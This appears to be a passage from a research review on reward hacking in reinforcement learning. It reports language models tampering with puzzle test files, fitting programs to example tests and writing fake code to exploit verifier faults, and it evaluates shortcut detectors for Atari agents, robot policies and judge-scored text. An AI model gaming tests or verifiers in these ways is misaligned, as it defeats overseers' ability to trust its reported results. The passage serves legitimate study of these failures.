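
A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so training never creates an output that the base model could not already produce. The disagreement is about whether training raises the fraction of verifier-accepted outputs that are wrong. Li and colleagues measure this fraction on each prompt and call the average over prompts the hack fraction. Pure selection would leave it at the base model's level.

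Whether an audit before training is enough depends on the answer. Suppose samples from the base model show that on each prompt, 2% of the accepted outputs exploit a gap in the tests. Under pure selection, the figure will still be 2% after training, and an engineer may tolerate that. If training can turn 2% into 90%, an engineer who relies on the audit will know about the gap but badly underestimate how often the trained model exploits it.

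### What counts as growth

A high rate of exploitation after training doesn't prove that training created the shortcut, since selection makes every accepted output more common. On a task the model can't solve, selection alone could raise exploitation from one try in a thousand to 100%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a training run on coding tasks in which exploitation rose from a measured 0.0% to 49.8%. The untrained model solved only about 40% of the tasks, so selection of existing shortcuts on the rest could account for much of the rise.

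*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that imperfect rewards create new failures. Its evidence is that exploitation was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers. Training that only selected existing shortcuts would produce this pattern too, since the model has little reward to gain on questions it already answered correctly.

A fall in true accuracy is better evidence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) writes p for the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q for the wrong share of those, so the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). When p and q change slightly, accuracy changes by

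(1 − q)Δp − pΔq

If training only selects existing shortcuts, then q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, stays constant on each prompt, so accuracy rises whenever acceptance does. With q at 25%, an increase in acceptance from 40% to 90% raises accuracy from 30% to 67.5%. If accuracy instead falls to 20% as acceptance rises to 90%, q must have risen to about 78%.

### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that makes this comparison easy. The model must combine a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It can edit two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned files pass the returned test. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A separate program checks this, and training never uses the result. If an output earns only the proxy reward, the model must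 have tampered with a file.

The researchers collected about 16,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by tampering. o4-mini sometimes tampered without being asked when it could not find a solution.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO and no demonstrations, two learned to tamper and six got better at the puzzles. They then fine-tuned those six on the demonstrations and repeated the reinforcement learning, which all six began with almost no tampering. Qwen2.5 7B eventually tampered in 85.0% of its sampled outputs, and its true accuracy fell as the tampering spread. Accuracy also fell in Qwen3 8B. Selection alone can't explain those falls, so this is good evidence of growth.

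When the researchers removed the tampering examples from the demonstrations and trained Qwen2.5 7B again, tampering stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. For this model, then, the behaviour came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning made it more frequent.

The starting amount of tampering did not determine the final amount, though. Given the same demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever tampered, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B stayed below 20%. In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them examples of tampering. Llama 3.2 3B reached a tampering rate of about 80% in every case, but got there sooner with more examples. Qwen2.5 3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share of tampering examples and at roughly half with the larger shares.

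#### What carried over to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues also tested three trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed each model a few of the tests and used a language model to judge whether programs that passed those tests had merely been fitted to them. The share of passing programs judged to be fitted rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5 7B to 38% after reinforcement learning, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. In Qwen3 8B, it rose from 3% after the demonstrations to 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the share after reinforcement learning was 10% to 14% across the three models.

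The exploit took a different form on these problems, so the models had not simply memorised one trick. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators, which makes the exact rates uncertain. The result also concerns new prompts, where the selection theory makes no prediction. The result shows that auditing only the training task can miss part of the effect.

### When a rare trick beats a common mistake

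Deng and colleagues compare two kinds of error more directly in their coding experiments. In one setting, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, ordinary faulty attempts fairly often passed these tests without solving the problem, while programs written just to fit the examples were much rarer. Both kinds earned the same reward, but the programs written to fit the examples eventually dominated training.

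Pure selection would have kept the ratio between them constant on any one prompt. The ratio probably changed because fitting the examples works on every problem, whereas a particular bug helps only where the tests miss it. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that includes this kind of spread between prompts, so rewarding an exploit on one prompt can raise its probability on others. After they fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when exploits would make up half of a 4-billion-parameter model's outputs, with a typical error of 11.3%. This accuracy is indirect support for spread between prompts, because the researchers inferred the strength of the spread from the runs and did not switch it off in a real model.

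### Random and systematic verifier errors

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the experiments tested different kinds of verifier error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python exercises and corrupted the reward at random. Each time an exercise came up, they made a new random draw to determine whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of answers. When the probability of reversal (the noise rate) was 20% or less, the average score stayed within one point of the 0.890 that clean training reached. The loss was about two points at 30% noise and substantial from 40%. The uncertainty is wider than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

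The algebra of GRPO explains the tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group also reverses the value A that the algorithm assigns to each answer. If this happens with probability p, the average value is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its full strength. But this noise favours no particular wrong answer, so there is no shortcut for training to select or amplify. Li and colleagues group the result with the evidence for inheritance, although it measures only how much random error training can tolerate. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. In a single run with a small language model as the verifier, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the verifier's reward kept rising.

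In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with systematic ones on the same task, adding decimal numbers. They started with a perfect verifier and introduced one fault at a time. The table gives the share of new questions answered correctly.

| Planted fault | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
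| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The plateaus in the fourth and fifth rows are compatible with selection, which also leaves accuracy short of the maximum when the base model makes accepted errors. The collapse in the last row is incompatible with selection because accuracy ended below its starting point. The models had learned to write imitation code with an invented result. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same patterns, so they are not limited to small models.

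#### What a better audit could measure

The initial overall error rate did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted errors by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, but got a worse result. The outcome was easier to predict from how often the base model's outputs contained the rewarded phrase and whether those outputs were more or less accurate than average.

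The researchers estimated both from 9,216 samples, then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the fault. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the base model's outputs and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Both phrases went with slightly worse answers. Rewarding the more common phrase reduced the true reward to 0.02. With the rarer phrase, the true reward reached 0.89 because training on correct answers displaced the phrase before the model could exploit it. Phrases that went with better answers usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare.

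Models never exploited some of the reward faults. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so it never learned that the word was rewarded, and it improved about as much as it did with a perfect verifier. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that their model ignored the planted bonus in two of eight settings because the rewarded feature was too rare in those settings. An audit before training can therefore be useful if it records more than the number of errors.

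### How prompts push on one another

Li and colleagues propose that both camps are right about their own experiments. They start from the fact that one network answers every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others.

Take a wrong answer h that the verifier accepts on some prompts and rejects on the rest, and let V be the model's pass rate, which for simplicity is the same everywhere. Training compares each reward with the average. On an accepting prompt, h earns 1 against an average of V, so the update pushes it up by 1 − V. On a rejecting prompt it earns 0, so the update pushes it down by V. Each push counts with a weight w, which is larger the more often the model writes h on that prompt and the more strongly an update there carries over. The net push on h is proportional to

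Σ₊ w(1 − V) − Σ₋ wV = W(u − V)

where Σ₊ sums over accepting prompts, Σ₋ sums over rejecting prompts, W is the total weight and u is the share of that weight on accepting prompts. The answer becomes more probable if u is greater than V and less probable if it is smaller.

Suppose ten prompts have equal weight and the pass rate is 50%. An answer that works on eight of them gets a net push of 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +3, and one that works on two gets −3. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, the answer that works on eight prompts gets 8 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = −1, so training can amplify an error early and suppress it later.

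The formula covers only how updates to an answer on one prompt affect the same answer on other prompts. Updates to other answers matter about as much in the researchers' own model. When they computed the exact push between prompts, the formula's sign matched it for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts.

### The multiplication experiment

To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained a network with 101,706 parameters to multiply single digits. With only 64 questions and 100 possible two-digit answers, they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. On each question, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied only the wrong answer's universality, the share of questions on which the verifier accepted that same answer. An ordinary audit of the verifier would give the same error rate each time.

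The base model was right 44.1% of the time and had a hack fraction of 0.128. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced the hack fraction to 0.025 and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one accepted wrong answer, the average hack fraction ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%.

A control experiment links the difference to shared parameters. The researchers gave each question its own copy of the same base model, so updates from one question could not affect another. Universality then had almost no effect, and accuracy reached 95.9% when one wrong answer was accepted for every question.

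Another control kept the base model the same and changed only which questions accepted a particular wrong answer. This base model wrote that answer about equally often on every question. Training suppressed the answer even when half the questions accepted it, as the formula predicts once the pass rate exceeds 50%.

#### Seeds and step sizes

The evidence for the rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is much weaker than the evidence for the fall to 0.025. The 0.160 is the mean of ten runs that ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56. Their median was 0.11, below the base value, and the mean would also be 0.11 without the run that ended at 0.56.

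The result also depends on the step size, which sets how far each update moves the network. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction from the base model.

| Step size | A different wrong answer for each question | The same wrong answer for all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

In every row, exploitation ends higher when the wrong answer works everywhere. The same holds with GRPO and with a simpler training algorithm, except at one step size so large that training broke down. But the dispute is about whether exploitation ends above or below its starting point, and here that depends on the step size as well as on whether the wrong answer works everywhere.

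Keeping the trained model close to the base model is an obvious safeguard, but it limits accuracy. When each question had a different wrong answer, a strong penalty for departing from the base model raised the hack fraction back to its starting value and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a similar trade-off, in which a stronger penalty suppressed exploitation but also held accuracy to within three points of the untrained model's.

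#### Two patches of equal size

Li and colleagues then asked which errors an engineer should fix first. They prepared a base model that gave two kinds of wrong answer that the verifier accepted. One was the same for all 64 questions, and the other was different for each question. One patch made the verifier reject the shared answer, and another made it reject all the individual ones. Each patch eliminated 64 accepted errors, so they were equally good by a simple count.

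With a step size of 0.001, the model reached 98.7% accuracy after the patch for the shared error and 90.9% after the other patch. At 0.003, the gap averaged 38 points (95% interval 22 to 55). The verifier's reward stayed above 97% throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing parameters across questions explains only part of the gap. Models with separate parameters for each question still showed a gap of 6 points, because the base model made the two kinds of error at different rates. Subtracting those 6 points leaves a gap of 32 points at the larger step size but only 2 at the smaller, where the interval includes zero.

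### Does the explanation fit the language models?

Universality does roughly separate the language-model results.

| Experiment | Where the error earns reward | Change from the base model | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, weak tests | Usually one exercise | No clear growth | Selection |
| Khalifa and colleagues, tampering | Every puzzle | Large growth in some models | Amplification |
| Deng and colleagues, fitting the examples | Every problem | Overtook commoner errors | Amplification |
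| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | Every question | Accuracy collapsed | Amplification |

The shortcuts in the option-A and tool-cue experiments also count as amplification, since they earned reward wherever the artifact appeared and were largely absent before training. The same is true of the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, where models learned to exploit a verifier that checked only the labels.

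The match is encouraging but loose. Nobody has measured the weighted share u in any of these language models, and the experiments also differ in model, task and length of training. The errors that work everywhere are mostly tricks that look deliberate, while Zhang's are unintentional bugs, so the type of error could explain the results instead. The theory also predicts that errors confined to single exercises should have become rarer among accepted programs, as they did in the multiplication experiment at small step sizes, but their share stayed flat for two of Zhang's three models.

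### An experiment that would decide

Li and colleagues suggest measuring u in a real language model and checking whether it predicts which errors grow. A controlled version could use Countdown-Code, where the true reward is exact. Researchers would start from one fine-tuned model that occasionally tampers and vary how many puzzles have a protected test, so that tampering earns the reward on 2%, 10%, 50% or 100% of puzzles. The prompt should not reveal which puzzles are protected, or the model could learn to tamper only where it works. To keep the verifier's error rate constant, the verifier would accept one wrong answer specific to each protected puzzle.

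The comparison needs many samples per puzzle before and after training, at least two step sizes, and about ten runs per condition, because runs varied widely in the small network. That makes 80 runs. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 runs, so at the same average per run, 80 runs would take roughly 2,200 GPU hours.

If training only selects shortcuts, tampering's share of the accepted outputs on each exploitable puzzle should stay at its original level, however many puzzles reward tampering. If Li and colleagues are right, the share should fall when few puzzles reward tampering and rise when most do. If the share rose regardless of how many puzzles reward tampering, that would be evidence against both views, and even an audit that measured universality could underestimate exploitation.

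## Does a lower score on a changed test prove a shortcut?

Suppose the staff take the yellow labels off the warehouse shelves, and the robot's success rate falls from 95% to 40%. The robot may have been following the labels, but the drop could have other causes. Bare shelves might be harder for the camera to pick out, and they look unlike anything in the robot's training. Peeling off the labels may also have scraped away some of the numbers. Any of these could lower the score of a robot that had always matched the numbers.

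The same objection applies to every neutralised or crossed test: the change may have made the task harder, made it unfamiliar or damaged it.

### Making the task easier

If a policy fails at an easier version of its training task, difficulty can't be the reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in HackAtari, a collection of changed Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers overwrite values in the console's memory while a game runs, for example to stop the traffic, remove enemies or recolour a paddle. The collection has more than 224 variations of 33 games, most of them meant to simplify the original.

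They took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on the changed ones with no further training. The agents came from six training algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA. The researchers measured how much each agent's score changed by

PC = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

where M is the agent's score on the original game, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same two scores on the changed game. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent is now no better than random play. Subtracting the random score matters because some changes also alter how many points the game hands out. In one version of *Asterix*, random play earns about 2,060 points instead of 219. DQN's raw score there fell by 63%, but its advantage over random play fell by 82%.

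The table shows five of the changes, with the score on the original game first and the score on the changed game second.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
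| *Kangaroo*: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: new maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

IMPALA held up best of the six, but even its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Nobody has isolated the part of IMPALA that makes it more robust.

#### The comparison with people

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and analysed results from 128 of them, about eight or nine per game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes playing it for a score and 15 minutes playing the changed version. People improved on 13 of the 15 games.

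Everyone played the original game first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It could easily explain the small rise in *Breakout*, from 8 to 10, but is a less likely explanation for *Freeway*, where people's scores doubled once the cars stopped. People could also adapt during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' networks were fixed.

PC compares each player only with itself. In *Pong*, DQN's score collapsed to −15, which was still within the range of uncertainty around the human average of −12. Yet PC was −86% for DQN and +55% for people, mainly because DQN had started out as an excellent player and the people as poor ones.

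It is doubtful that the changes simplified the two games in which people did not improve. One change to *Bank Heist* adds police cars that constantly chase the player, though robbing a bank also earns more points. The new maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* is not obviously easier. In that maze, the advantage over random play fell by 98% for PPO and 37% for people, so the change did not make the game easier for either.

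#### Easier but still unfamiliar

A changed game can be easier for people and still show a network images unlike any it has encountered. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but most of their results can't establish this. To attribute a failure to a shortcut, we need to know which artifact the agent was relying on. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, moving cars are part of the task. An agent that had learned to wait for cars to pass might wait forever for a parked one, even if it had never relied on an artifact.

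A second *Freeway* variation supports this reading. When the cars stopped at the edge, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39, and two other agents also beat their original scores. All three scored 8 or less in the version in the table. So these agents could cross a road with stationary traffic, but their success depended on where the cars stood.

*Kangaroo* fits the faulty-reward explanation better. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had found that punching monkeys earns more than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys removes that source of reward. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level. The zeros in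 the table therefore reveal a real fault, but it was already present in the original game, where counting rescued joeys would have exposed it.

A colour change may lower an agent's score because the agent no longer recognises the objects. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive masks marking where the objects are instead of the raw picture. When the player in *Boxing* turned red, PPO's score on raw pictures fell from 99 to −1. With one kind of mask it fell from 94 to 80, and with another it stayed at 96. The pixel-based agent had probably lost track of which boxer it controlled. Masks and similar object descriptions helped much less with gameplay changes, most of which still caused large drops.

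### The hidden paddle in Pong

The evidence from *Pong* is stronger because the researchers knew what the artifact was. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the agent should move its paddle to meet the ball. But the computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. An agent can do very well by keeping its paddle level with the opponent's. The ball also flickers, which makes the opponent's paddle the steadier signal.

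Delfosse and colleagues discovered this by accident. They had built agents whose decisions people can read. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as vertical distance, and then picks an action with a decision tree. In *Pong*, the researchers found that the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

They then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing as before. This is a neutralised test, since the ball is still visible and the agent still has to return it. The readable agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep networks trained with PPO. Agents trained with DQN had similar drops.

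Before the test, Delfosse and colleagues had made importance maps for the deep networks. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that most influence a network's decision. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was watching the game properly. But a map shows only where the influential pixels are, not what the network does with them. It would highlight the opponent's paddle whether the agent used it to plan a shot past the opponent or to guess the height of the ball.

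Hiding the opponent's paddle does not make the game unplayable, because the ball alone provides enough information to win. Delfosse and colleagues showed this by training readable agents with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These agents played well whether the paddle was visible or hidden, often by returning steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach.

The deep networks might still have failed because a screen with one paddle was unlike the screens they were trained on. The variation in which the opponent stands still reduces this worry, because every object stays visible and only the relation between the opponent's paddle and the ball changes. It works as a crossed test, since an agent that followed the opponent's paddle would now move to the wrong height as the ball approached. PPO's score still fell from 18 to −15. IMPALA's score fell by only three points, so training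 on ordinary *Pong* doesn't always make an agent depend on the opponent.

Blüml and colleagues report only scores for this variation. A record of paddle positions would be more direct evidence, because an agent that follows the opponent should hold its paddle near the height where the opponent stopped. There is no reason to expect this from an agent that the change merely disrupted.

### Counting actions that follow the artifact

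Gerigk and colleagues kept this kind of record for robots, as in the first section's example of brown and white backgrounds. Their shortcut rate is the share of all crossed runs in which the policy attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the task in the instruction. Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model by counting needless web searches with and without a cue.

In another of their simulated experiments, a robot arm had to pick up a bowl from one of two places, and each task had its own camera angle during training. The crossed test swapped the angles. A test run counted as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed. The table gives averages over three training runs for the largest difference in angle.

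| Model | Success, familiar angle | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate, crossed | Neither, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

All six models had similarly low success rates on the crossed test, but their shortcut rates differed. The first three almost always reached for the bowl that matched the camera angle, while SmolVLA never did. The shortcut rate also separates a model's choice of target from its skill at completing the task. MiniVLA completed the task in only half of its familiar runs, but on the crossed test it reached for the bowl that matched the angle every time.

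Intermediate rates are harder to interpret. With only two bowls, a policy that picked one at random would match the camera angle about half the time, so SmolVLA-V1's 45% doesn't prove that it followed the angle. Its rate also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points. It would help to compare this rate with how often the same policy reaches for the wrong bowl when the angle is familiar. Using more bowls would also help, since random choices would then match the angle less often.

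#### When a policy depends on a cue without following it

A shortcut rate of zero also doesn't prove that a policy is free of shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues also developed a training method, task scrubbing, that makes policies rely more on the instruction. A small extra network is trained to predict the task from the policy's visual features, while training keeps changing those features so that the prediction fails. The instruction then becomes a more reliable source of information about the task than the visual features.

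In the experiment with coloured backgrounds, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success on the crossed test from 5% to 86% and barely changed its success on familiar pairings. Its shortcut rate stayed at zero. The failures therefore came from how the model had learned from the paired demonstrations, not from the crossed scenes being too hard or too damaged. Perhaps a background that contradicted the instruction left the robot unable to carry out either task. Counting only the actions that follow the cue would miss this kind of dependence on the background.

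The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers chose the scrubbing strength separately for each model and task, using one training run, partly by checking which setting gave the best crossed results. Scrubbing also sometimes failed. With the camera angles, one of π0.5's three training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90% after scrubbing.

In tests on a physical two-armed robot, shortcut rates were higher when the cue was stronger. The robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, and the cup's colour matched the side during training. In the crossed test, SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of runs and took the shortcut in 0%, while SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in 57.5% and took the shortcut in 17.5%. When a blue towel in the background also marked one of the sides, the shortcut rates rose to 27.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for SmolVLA-V1. Each figure comes from one trained model and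 40 crossed runs.

#### A measure that needs no robot runs

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a sign of the shortcut inside the network. They averaged the activity of its action-producing part over the starting scenes of each familiar pairing, which gave one reference point per task. For a crossed scene, they calculated the action margin

m = (d₁ − d₂) / D

where d₁ is the distance from the scene's activity to the reference point for the instructed task, d₂ is the distance to the one that shares its visual cue, and D is the distance between the two reference points. If d₁ is 3, d₂ is 1 and D is 4, the margin is 0.5. Positive values mean that the activity is closer to the cue's side.

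Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the margin correlated with the shortcut rate at 0.83 on Kendall's rank measure. It uses only the first image of each run, so clumsy movements or a dropped bowl can't affect it. But computing it still requires crossed scenes, which can't be made without knowing the cue. All of these policies learned from demonstrations, so it is unclear how well the margin works for policies trained on reward.

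### Training a control without the artifact

A changed test can lower a policy's score because it is unfamiliar or damaged in ways nobody has noticed. Those problems should also lower the score of a control policy trained in the same way but on data without the artifact. If both scores fall by the same amount, the artifact in the training data isn't the cause.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, used this design to audit GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for RLVR. Its makers hid passages from real documents and had a language model write wrong alternatives. Only the right answer is original text, so a policy could learn to spot it without doing the reasoning.

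Xin first checked whether the difference was detectable. A simple classifier received five surface statistics for each option, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. It scored 0.562 over 315,499 options, where chance is 0.5. It scored about 0.58 for mathematics and for science and engineering, but only 0.416 for code. In all ten code questions that Xin inspected, the wrong answers were copies of the right one with a single small change, such as a reversed "less than" sign, so they hardly differed in style.

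For the control data, Xin had all the options paraphrased, both right and wrong. The code options got only new variable names, formatting and comments, because paraphrasing might have fixed their deliberate bugs. Xin then used GRPO to train one policy on the original questions and another on the same number of paraphrased questions.

| Training data | Original test | Paraphrased test | Adversarial test | Gap between the last two |
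|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased (control) | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 0.027 |

The adversarial test used paraphrased questions but restored one wrong answer to its original wording. Xin expected a policy that relied on the artifact to choose that answer more often, which would widen the gap. The gap was slightly smaller than the control's, so Xin concluded that the policy had not exploited the artifact.

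In the first two columns of results, the policy trained on original questions lost 7.1 points when Xin paraphrased the test, and the control lost 6.6 points, although its training data no longer contained the artifact. Without the control, the whole 7.1-point drop could be mistaken for the effect of a shortcut, but only the half-point difference could come from what the first policy learned from the original text. The other 6.6 points may come from paraphrases that blurred the right answers, or from a preference for original text that both policies inherited from their shared starting model.

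#### How much the null result is worth

The adversarial test is flawed because a language model wrote the restored wrong answer, which Xin describes as authentic-looking. In the original training questions, machine-written answers were always wrong. A policy that had learned this artifact should therefore avoid the restored answer, which would raise its score and shrink the gap. A proper crossed test would pair a human-written wrong answer with a machine-written right one. The comparison between the original and paraphrased tests doesn't have this flaw, and it gives no sign that the policy used the artifact.

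Both comparisons are weak evidence, however, because neither policy was good at the task. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and the overall scores ranged from 19% to 30%. Mathematics scores were between 10% and 17%, well below chance, perhaps because many outputs contained no valid letter. Training lasted only 60 steps, so the policies had little chance to learn the task or a shortcut. The artifact was also faint, so using it would have earned little extra reward.

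Xin trained each policy only once and tested it on 900 questions. If we treat the four accuracies behind the two gaps as independent, the difference between the gaps has a margin of error of about five points, much more than the 0.6 points observed. The results also vary by subject. In science and engineering, the first policy had the larger gap, 0.063 compared with 0.050, although Xin writes that the control's gap there was at least as large. As Xin acknowledges, the experiment is evidence against a shortcut that is easy to learn but can't rule out one that takes longer.

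### Comparing surface changes with content changes

Another approach is to make two separate changes to the same output, one to its surface and one to its content, and compare how they affect its score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) introduces a test of this kind for language models that learn from a judge model's scores. Only the judge processes the altered text. The policy doesn't act again, so an unfamiliar task can't make it perform worse.

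The Evaluator Stress Test makes five format variants of each output, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. It also makes five content variants, by paraphrasing the text or extracting its main points while keeping the layout. If J(y) is the judge's score for output y, the two effects are

Δ_format = J(y) − average J(format variants)

Δ_content = J(y) − average J(content variants)

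and the test combines them into

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

where ε is a small number that is meant to prevent division by zero. The test flags an output if G is above 0.6, a threshold that Akter and colleagues chose using examples labelled by people.

#### Checking that the changes do no damage

Akter and colleagues check each variant automatically. One program measures how similar the variant is in meaning to the original, and another checks whether each text implies the other. About 94% of the format variants and 92% of the content variants passed. People who compared 100 pairs of each type agreed in 87% of cases that the meaning was the same.

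These checks also directly measure how much damaged variants matter. When format variants failed the checks, the share of honest outputs that the test wrongly flagged rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. Stricter checks cut false alarms to 3.1%, but also cut the share of gaming that the test caught from 78.6% to 71.3%. Automatic checks still miss some damage. In 23 cases, people found that a variant had changed the meaning even though it passed, and the test's scores for those cases agreed poorly with human labels.

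#### The paper's own example

According to Akter and colleagues, G always lies between 0 and 1. Their two case studies contradict this.

| Case | Judge's score | Human score | Δ_format | Δ_content | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive text with many bullet points | 8.2 | 5.1 | +0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |
| Clear, concise summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | +0.08 | +0.15 | 0.35 |

In the first case, G is 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12), or about 1.6. Δ_content is negative because the judge scored the reworded versions higher than the original, and the formula doesn't account for that. The test still gives the right verdict here, since 1.6 is above 0.6. But if the rewording had improved the score by 0.40 instead of 0.12, G would be 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.40), or about −3.4, and the test would pass an output with worse wording and the same dependence on format.

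The same problem affects the paper's mathematical guarantee that, when G exceeds a threshold τ, the judge's score exceeds the true quality by at least τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_content, minus an allowance for errors in the checks. With τ at 0.6 and Δ_content at −0.12, that minimum is −0.18 before the allowance, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the judge overrated the output. Replacing negative effects with zero would keep G in its range and give the first case a value of about 1.

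A second difficulty is that the content variants have to pass the same checks for unchanged meaning, so a good judge should give a faithful paraphrase nearly the same score as the original. Δ_content would then be close to zero, and even a tiny effect of format would push G towards 1. For example, an excellent answer that lost 0.02 points without its headings and nothing when paraphrased would get a G of about 1, so the test would flag it. The test would be easier to interpret if the content variants made the answer worse, for instance by replacing a correct figure with a wrong one, because a judge that responds to content should then lower its score.

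#### What the accuracy figures cover

Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 human-labelled examples. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that people also considered gaming, and recall is the share of gaming outputs that the system flagged. The paper gives the same two figures as the result for one task, summarisation, with one judge, while other tables give overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%.

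These figures are for a system that combines the stress test with two other detectors, which track whether the judge still agrees with people and whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. Removing the stress test lowered the system's F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so the test contributes something. Alone, it caught 76% of the gaming that depended on format, but only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and made-up citations, because those earn the same undeserved score in any layout.

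The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for the stress test on 2,156 reinforcement learning runs in games and simulated robots. However, its appendix attributes these results to six other detectors, which look for signs such as unusual action sequences or a reward that has drifted away from the true objective. None of these detectors makes a change and measures its effect. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for the same detectors, without using a stress test. The figures are therefore not evidence that comparing surface and content changes works for game-playing agents or robots.

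## Is it enough to check the output?

Checking an existing output avoids the problems of changed tests because the policy doesn't have to act again. But a policy that relied on an artifact can also produce a correct output, so someone still has to examine how the policy reached it.

### Renaming the trains

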